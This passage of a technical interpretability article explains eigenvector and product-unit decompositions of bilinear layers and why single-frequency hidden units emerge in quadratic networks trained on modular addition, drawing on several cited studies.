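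x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

Two eigenvector units have strength ½ each and a total penalty of 6·(½)^(2/3) ≈ 3.78. So the unit with the lower penalty multiplies x₁ by x₂, whereas the eigenvectors mix the two inputs.

The same thing happens whenever one output has eigenvalues of both signs. If a and b are the coordinates along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ and −μ, then

λa² − μb² = (√λ·a + √μ·b)(√λ·a − √μ·b).

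Each factor has squared length λ + μ, so the product unit has strength λ + μ and a penalty of 3(λ + μ)^(2/3). This is always less than 3λ^(2/3) + 3μ^(2/3), because the 2/3 power is concave.

| Function | Penalty with eigenvector units | Penalty with one product unit and eigenvectors for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 3.78 | 3 |
| 4x₁² − 3x₃² | 13.80 | 10.98 |
| 4x₁² + x₂² − 3x₃² | 16.80 | 13.98 |

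In the last row, the product unit combines the eigenvalues 4 and −3. Combining 1 with −3 would give 15.12, which is worse because the remaining strengths are more equal.

If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, eigenvector units are still the cheapest. To see this for positive eigenvalues, rescale each unit to the form (u·x)(v·x), where u and v both have squared length c, and write it as

(½(u + v)·x)² − (½(u − v)·x)².

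Dropping the subtracted squares leaves a network of squares whose eigenvalues are at least those of M. The vector ½(u + v) has squared length at most c, and exactly c only if u = v, so dropping the subtracted squares doesn't raise the penalty. The penalty is therefore at least that of M's eigenvectors, by the result for squares. So a minimum-norm bilinear layer for 4x₁² + x₂² has w parallel to v in every active unit, and the units are eigenvectors.

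With several outputs, two eigenvector units can merge in this way only if their outgoing vectors are parallel. Otherwise the merged unit would feed the outputs in the wrong proportions.

### Eigenvectors in trained image models

Pearce and colleagues don't interpret the hidden units. They choose an output direction u and combine the interaction matrices into one,

Q = u₁M₁ + … + u_K M_K,

so that xᵀQx is the layer's output along u. They then use the symmetric part of Q, whose eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular and have length one. With eigenvalues λᵢ, the output along u is

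λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …,

with no interactions between different eigenvectors. Keeping only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the closest matrix of lower rank in Frobenius norm.

Their image classifiers consist of a linear embedding of the pixels, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer. For MNIST, each digit's output weights give a direction u. Few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit are large. The leading positive eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits when projected back to pixels. For the digit 5, the first two respond to the top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom part. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors look more like edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

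*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the method, kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The later paper compares models trained from different random starts and finds cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between their top eigenvectors, depending on model size. This is good evidence that the runs learned similar functions. It doesn't show that the eigenvectors are the right parts to divide a function into, because any fixed procedure applied to similar functions would usually give similar results.

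A test with a known answer addresses that question more directly. In a public interpretability challenge, a classifier had to output "true" for MNIST images that resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version and decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden picture. The method succeeded using only the weights. But the rule depends mainly on one direction, so the test couldn't show whether eigenvectors separate several features that aren't perpendicular.

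### Eigenvectors in language models

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that describe a layer's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a six-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, they examined a feature they call "not-good". It is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely to follow. Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

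An input feature for sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. A negation feature alone also produces very little output. When both features are present, the output is large, and the paper compares this to an AND gate.

The product form describes the same circuit more directly. With a and b the input's coordinates along the two eigenvectors,

0.62a² − 0.66b² ≈ (0.79a + 0.81b)(0.79a − 0.81b).

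The second factor is nearly zero for a feature whose a and b are about equal, and the first is nearly zero for a feature whose a and b are nearly opposite. So one factor roughly measures sentiment and the other negation, and the output is their product. On its own, this output would have a weight penalty of 3.54 as one product unit and 4.46 as two eigenvector units. The trained layer may not contain such a unit, and Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the circuit. Still, when two eigenvalues of opposite sign dominate, it seems sensible to look at the factors as well as the eigenvectors.

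The paper also reports a broader test on the small model and on two transformers with 12 and 16 layers trained on web text. When an output feature was active, its correlation with an approximation from a single eigenvector averaged about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times as long raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. The low-rank structure therefore depends partly on the chosen output directions and not only on the layer.

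Few deployed models allow this analysis directly. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default and says that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model may take less compute. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, gradually removing the nonlinearity over 120 million tokens. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead approximates ordinary layers with quadratic functions, which also have interaction matrices.

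### Weight decay, noise and readable eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues also measured how regularisation changes the MNIST eigenvectors. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues but hardly changed the leading eigenvectors. Adding Gaussian noise to the input images made the eigenvectors cleaner, with fewer stray pixels near the edges. (The main text associates more noise with a spectrum of lower rank, but the measurements in the appendix show more important eigenvalues, not fewer.)

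The measurements fit what the two methods penalise. The cost of strength under weight decay grows as its 2/3 power, which favours a few large terms. Noise of variance s² on every input makes the output xᵀMx fluctuate with variance

4s²‖Mx‖² + 2s⁴‖M‖².

The last term contains the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is 16 for a single eigenvalue of 4 but 8 for two eigenvalues of 2. Under squared loss, noise would therefore favour spreading the function over more directions. The MNIST models are classifiers trained with a different loss, so this is only a plausible explanation.

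In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise to the input of every layer, which raised validation accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Weight decay removed some fine-grained noise from the eigenvector images but lowered accuracy. Using both methods together gave the same accuracy as using neither. Pearce and colleagues suggest that regularisation may help find more interpretable weights among the many that perform equally well.

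Two classifiers can have the same accuracy without computing the same function, though, since they may treat unusual pixels differently. Once the input representation and the output direction are fixed, equivalent hidden units give the same Q and hence the same eigenvectors. Weight decay can therefore improve these eigenvectors only by changing the function, not by choosing among equivalent hidden units.

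### What the eigenvectors depend on

The best argument for eigenvectors is that they depend only on Q. Splitting a unit, reordering units or replacing two squares by a product leaves Q unchanged, so the analysis doesn't depend on which of many equivalent layers training found. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the eigenvectors are also unique up to sign. An analysis of individual hidden units has neither guarantee in a wide layer.

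But the eigenvectors of Q must be perpendicular, whatever features the network uses. In the two-output example, the eigenvectors of M₂ lie at about 13.3 and 103.3 degrees, so they match neither the shared features, at 0 and 45 degrees, nor the eigenvectors of M₁. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality may limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest dictionary methods that would relax it. In their earlier paper, they note that a squared response can mix two meanings even within one eigenvector. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to strokes of two different slopes, one through its positive pixels and the other through its negative pixels.

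The example also shows how much the eigenvectors depend on the output direction. Choosing u = (−1, 1) gives Q = w₁w₁ᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the original feature. In a single-layer model trained on TinyStories, the earlier paper started with the output direction for the word "swim" and found mainly grammatical features that would fit any verb. Subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs gave eigenvectors for aquatic animals and for water in other contexts, such as rain and baths. Each decomposition is exact for its own output direction.

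For a classifier, even the predicted probabilities don't determine each class's matrix. Adding the same matrix to every Mₖ changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but it can change every eigenvector. Weight decay removes this ambiguity, because shifting the output weights of all classes by a common vector doesn't affect the predictions, and the sum of squares is smallest when those weights average zero across classes. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the interaction matrices of the ten digits therefore add up to zero. The difference between two classes' matrices is the same whatever common matrix is added, since it cancels.

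Like principal components, the eigenvectors depend on the units in which we measure the inputs. If we measure x₁ in units twice as large, it becomes z = x₁/2, and the function x₁x₂ becomes 2zx₂. The new eigenvectors are again at 45 degrees to the axes, so in the old units they respond to x₁/2 + x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The factors x₁ and x₂ are the same in both descriptions, and the two-output method is also unaffected because it never uses an angle.

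This matters for the MNIST models because Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors after the embedding. Replacing the embedding matrix E by GE, and the incoming matrices W and V by WG⁻¹ and VG⁻¹, preserves the function for any invertible G. If G stretches some directions, it generally changes which patterns the eigenvectors show when projected back to pixels. Weight decay removes this freedom too. At minimum norm,

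EEᵀ = WᵀW + VᵀV,

and only rotations remain, which turn the eigenvectors but leave their pixel images as they were. These images are therefore well defined at a minimum of the L2 penalty. The models were trained with AdamW, however, so one would have to check how nearly the equation holds.

Comparing whole functions avoids choosing either units or eigenvectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a similarity score between −1 and 1 for symmetrised tensors, which equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of house-number digits to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The diamond produced this label 96 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. The similarity score showed a larger gap between the models from before and after this training (0.24) than a comparison of their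 outputs on clean images did (0.09). For the digit 9 alone, the gap in the score was 0.43.

Scores below 1 still depend on the chosen metric. The functions x₁² and x₂² have similarity 0 if we compare their interaction matrices entry by entry, but 1/3 if we compare their outputs on independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the Gaussian version, which needs no data but assumes that such inputs are a reasonable standard.

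Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, make a stronger claim for orthogonal components. They argue that bilinear layers learn the components of a target matrix independently, so one could later remove a component without disturbing the others. Their derivation assumes that the learned matrix already shares the target's singular directions, from which independence follows almost at once. The derivation also covers only one target matrix at a time. M₁ and M₂ have no eigenvectors in common, so no single set of perpendicular components works for both outputs, and removing an eigenvector of M₁ would generally disturb the second output.

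Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, describe the activity of language models with a dictionary of quadratic features xᵀWx, some built from one squared direction and others from several. Features with several directions gave lower reconstruction error. In Qwen 3.5, one of them responds to years, and they display it by projecting the model's activity onto three eigenvectors at once. The picture keeps its shape under any rotation within that three-dimensional space, so it doesn't depend on what each axis means. Autoencoders trained with different assumptions about the shape of features learned dictionaries with different entries that covered the same subspace of inputs.

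## Modular addition in quadratic networks: hidden units with a single frequency

The examples so far compared hidden units with features that someone had planted. Units trained on addition modulo p also have a simple description, but nobody built it in. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 71, the answer for 50 and 40 is 19.

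Each number has its own set of p inputs, of which exactly one is on. A hidden unit therefore has a weight u(a) for every possible first number, a weight v(b) for every second number and an outgoing weight w(c) for every answer. It adds

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

to the score of answer c, and the network chooses the answer with the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that small transformers solve this task with waves of the form cos(2πζa/p + α). The frequency ζ is the number of cycles the wave completes as a runs through the p numbers, and α is its phase. Such a wave places the numbers around a circle, so adding numbers means adding angles. The wave cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) is largest when c is the right answer.

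### Why a single frequency gives the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive these waves from a penalty on the weights. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. The penalty is the sum of the units' cubed norms, (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²)^(3/2). Wei and colleagues had proved that as the penalty becomes very weak, the network that minimises loss plus penalty approaches the largest margin possible for the size of its weights. It is therefore enough to find the networks with that margin.

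The proof replaces the smallest gap with the average gap over all inputs and all wrong answers. The average is never below the smallest gap, and it is a sum with one term for each unit, so we can study the units one at a time. Adding a constant to w changes no gap, so we can assume w averages zero. The terms u(a)²w(c) and v(b)²w(c) then average to zero, which leaves only 2u(a)v(b)w(c).

Now split u, v and w into waves, and let Uⱼ, Vⱼ and Wⱼ be the norms of their parts at frequency j, with phases αⱼ, βⱼ and γⱼ. Products of waves with different frequencies also average to zero, so the unit's average gap is proportional to the sum over j of

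UⱼVⱼWⱼ cos(αⱼ + βⱼ − γⱼ).

The cosine is largest when γⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ. If the three parts have total squared norm nⱼ², the product of their norms is at most (nⱼ²/3)^(3/2), with equality when the norms are equal. This bound grows faster than nⱼ², so for a unit of given norm, the average gap is largest when the unit has a single frequency. Dividing the squared norm equally between two frequencies gives 2·(½)^(3/2), or 71 per cent, of that largest gap.

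The proof still needs a network of such units whose smallest gap equals the average. Morwani and colleagues build one by combining eight units for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, 4(p − 1) in total, so that every input has the same gap and all wrong answers have the same score. This network reaches the upper bound. Any other network that reaches it must also consist of single-frequency units and have equal gaps. A function with equal gaps contains every frequency, and each unit supplies only one, so each frequency must have at least one unit. The theorem holds when p is an odd prime, the network has at least 4(p − 1) units and training uses all p² pairs.

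### Experiments on addition and permutations

The same argument covers some other groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. In the permutation group S₃, for example, the network receives two reorderings of three objects and must return the result of doing one after the other. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that combining elements multiplies their matrices, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, whose entries are the sine and cosine at one frequency.

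Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks on addition modulo 71 and on three permutation groups:

| Task | Group elements | Units the theorem requires | Units trained | Steps | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 71 | 280 | 500 | 40,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| S₃ | 6 | 18 | 30 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S₄ | 24 | 126 | 200 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S₅ | 120 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 75,000 | 10⁻⁵ |

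For addition, they measured the share of power in each unit's input weights at that unit's strongest frequency. This share varied at the start of training and ended at almost exactly 1 for every unit. The units were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies, and the margin approached the predicted maximum. In the permutation networks, each unit also became concentrated in a single representation.

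This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find the solution the theorem describes, but the training was unusual. The gradient becomes tiny once the network fits the data, so Morwani and colleagues repeatedly doubled the learning rate, from 0.05 to 51.2 for addition and to about 1,600 for S₃ and S₄.

They also trained a ReLU network on addition with the ordinary L2 penalty. Its units were nearly pure, with about 90 per cent of their power at one frequency. This run changed both the nonlinearity and the penalty, so we can't tell which change caused the remaining impurity.

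The theorem constrains each unit less for permutations than for modular addition. The largest representation of S₅ uses 6 × 6 matrices, so a unit with that representation can have a weight vector anywhere in a space of 36 dimensions out of 120. For addition modulo 71, a single frequency restricts the weight vector to 2 dimensions out of 71.

### The frequency is fixed but the phases are free

In a largest-margin network for addition, the weights of a unit are

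u(a) = r cos(2πζa/p + α), v(b) = r cos(2πζb/p + β), w(c) = r cos(2πζc/p + α + β).

All three vectors have the same frequency and the same size r, and the two input phases determine the output phase. For a single unit, α and β can take any value.

Multiplying out the square gives the useful wave cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p) and eight unwanted ones, including one that is largest at c = 2a for suitable phases. The unwanted waves must cancel when we add up the units that share a frequency. If they do, they still cancel after we add one constant to α and another to β in all of those units, because this shifts each unwanted wave by the same amount in every unit. The useful wave and the norms don't change. With p = 71 there are 35 frequencies, each with two such constants, so the function and the penalty leave at least 70 angles undetermined.

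Wide networks have more freedom. A network with 500 units has about 14 per frequency. Each unit has a size and two phases, so 14 units have 42 numbers in total. Cancelling the unwanted waves and fixing the total strength of the frequency takes 15 equations, which typically leaves 27 numbers free. The sizes can vary because the penalty is proportional to a unit's contribution, as it was for parallel copies of a ReLU unit.

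We can therefore say that a unit works at frequency 1, but not that it detects numbers near 20. In another, equally good network, the unit's α could differ by a quarter turn, which would move its peak by about 18 numbers. The number of units at each frequency also depends partly on chance.

A unit's frequency is interpretable as well as determined, since it identifies the circle the unit uses to add. When the modulus isn't prime, the frequency can also correspond to division by a smaller number. With modulus 15, for example, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so a unit at that frequency depends only on the remainders of a and b after division by 3.

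### What the penalty, the outputs and the symmetry contribute

Without a penalty, the function doesn't determine the frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that memorises the addition table, with two units for each pair of numbers. Each of its weight vectors has a single nonzero entry, so the vector's power is spread evenly over all frequencies. This network makes no errors and has equal gaps. But with p = 71 and the same margin, its cubed-norm penalty is about 6 times that of the single-frequency network, even after the best rescaling of its units. Under ordinary weight decay, its penalty is about 11 times that of the network with eight units per frequency. Either penalty therefore rules out this kind of memorisation.

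The two penalties differ on units with mixed frequencies. Replacing a two-frequency unit with two single-frequency units leaves the average gap unchanged, because the gap is a sum over frequencies. It also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged but lowers the cubed-norm penalty. So under ordinary weight decay, the main step of the proof no longer favours single frequencies. Decay may still favour them indirectly, because a mixed unit produces additional unwanted waves that other units have to cancel, but Morwani and colleagues' theorem doesn't show this.

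The cubed-norm penalty isn't enough by itself either. In a quadratic network with one output, a penalty proportional to each unit's contribution left units of the same sign free to rotate. Modular addition differs in having p outputs. For a single answer c, the part of the interaction matrix that couples the two numbers has a 1 wherever a + b = c and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues all have the same magnitude, so waves are only one of many possible sets of eigenvectors.

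A second answer narrows down the possible weights, as the second output did in the last section. Multiplying the coupling matrix of one answer by the inverse of another's gives a matrix that shifts every number by a fixed amount. When p is prime, the eigenvalues of this shift are all different, and its eigenvectors are complex waves, one for each frequency and direction of rotation. A real weight vector combines the two directions, with any phase. Two answers are therefore enough to determine the frequencies but not the phases.

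These eigenvectors are simple because of symmetry. Adding 1 to both a and c turns every correct sum into another correct sum, so the matrices are shifts. Symmetry also justifies giving all inputs equal weight in the proof.

The symmetry doesn't have to be exact in the training data. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the same shift matrices, obtained from the statistics of the training examples. They then consider training on only part of the addition table, with some labels replaced by random numbers. For small weights, this scales down the leading term of the gradient and adds an error that has mean zero over random choices of the data and variance at most of order 1/p³.

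### Weight decay as a source of training signal

The margin argument compares finished networks but doesn't explain how training reaches one. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives weight decay a different role. Grokking is a network's improvement on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

In Tian's account, the output layer at first fits the training examples using the hidden units' random responses, which hardly change. A perfect fit would leave no error to train the hidden layer, but weight decay prevents one by keeping the output weights slightly too small. The remaining error, which is proportional to the decay strength when the decay is weak, produces a gradient for the hidden units. At this stage each unit's gradient depends only on its own response, so the units learn separately.

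Training then changes each unit's weights to increase an energy function, which measures how strongly the unit's response varies with the correct answer. For squared units of fixed norm and an odd modulus, Tian proves that every local maximum of the energy has a single frequency. In the notation used above, the energy is proportional to the sum of Uⱼ²Vⱼ², so dividing the weights equally between two frequencies halves it. The maximum is equally high at every frequency, so a unit's starting weights determine which one it learns.

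The phases are free here too. For modular addition the energy depends only on Uⱼ and Vⱼ, so every pair of phases α and β gives the same value. Tian's theorem lists only those of the maxima at which v is a mirror image of u, up to sign, which ties β to α.

In this theory, weight decay sets the speed at which the hidden units learn and does not choose among networks that compute the same function. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 71. Averaged over 15 random starts, the networks grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without decay. Tian concludes that decay is sufficient but not necessary, because other researchers have produced grokking without it, for instance with a large initial learning rate. Anything that keeps enough error flowing back to the hidden layer could have the same effect.

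The theory also offers a reason why all frequencies appear. Once the hidden layer has learned some of them, the gradient changes so that the energy has maxima only at the frequencies not yet learned.

### Results from 2026 with more, less or no decay

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyze how quadratic units that start from small random weights change under the loss gradient. The frequencies within a unit grow almost independently of each other. One frequency's growth accelerates until it dominates the unit, and this tends to be the frequency that starts with large amplitudes and with phases already close to the required relation. No penalty is needed to explain why one frequency outgrows the others.

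He and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU units with AdamW on the full addition table for p = 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared across the network. They then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with a squaring function but fell below 4 per cent with a cubing function. The theory of quadratic units therefore seems relevant to ReLU networks on this task.

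Their network applies the same weights to both numbers, so β = α and the output phase is 2α, which leaves one free phase per unit instead of two. As a result, the unwanted waves at c = 2a and c = 2b can no longer cancel, and even an ideal network raises the outputs for those answers half as much as the output for the right answer.

Weight decay mattered more when He and colleagues trained on only 75 per cent of the pairs, with a decay of 2.0. The network first memorised the training data, with several frequencies in each unit. Decay later removed the weaker frequencies, and the test loss fell.

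Wang and colleagues varied the decay directly, using GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) and training data in which 10 per cent of the labels were random:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all training labels, including the random ones, but gets 0 per cent on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | reaches almost 100 per cent on all three kinds of pairs |
| 0.0005 | generalises well and ignores the random labels |
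| 0.001 | fails to converge |

Most units shrank towards zero norm under weight decay, and the few that grew had nearly all their power at one frequency. Wang and colleagues describe decay as a survival threshold, since a unit disappears if none of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome the shrinkage. Decay therefore selects units by their growth during training, which is different from choosing the smallest network that computes a given function.

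A single unit trained without decay doesn't always become a wave. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, starts with a ReLU unit that responds only to the pair (0, 0), where it lowers the score of the right answer. Training reduces this response until the unit switches off and its weights stop changing, with their power spread equally over all frequencies. Random initialisation has a positive probability of producing similar starting points.

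This shows that following the gradient doesn't guarantee a single frequency. It doesn't contradict Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) units, and one unit can't solve the task anyway. With weight decay, a unit that had switched off would shrink to zero and could be ignored.

### Tasks without group structure

Tian's energy function is defined for any inputs, but Tian states that the analysis of its maxima relies on the group structure. The margin argument does too. For a general data set, the weighted average in the proof can include only examples where the gap is smallest, and the best units are those that increase this average the most. These units would depend on which training examples are hardest, and there is no reason to expect them to have a short description. Having several outputs may still help identify an image classifier's units, but nothing in these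 proofs suggests that those units would be as easy to interpret as waves.

In one result from Morwani and colleagues, the units do pick out the relevant inputs. The network receives n signs and must compute the product of k of them, using units that raise their input to the power k. With at least 2^(k−1) units and a matching penalty, every active unit in a largest-margin network uses exactly the k relevant signs, with weights of equal size. The researchers confirmed this in a network with 40 units that had to find 4 relevant signs among 10. The proof still relies on symmetry, because the other terms cancel only when the inputs include every combination of signs equally often.
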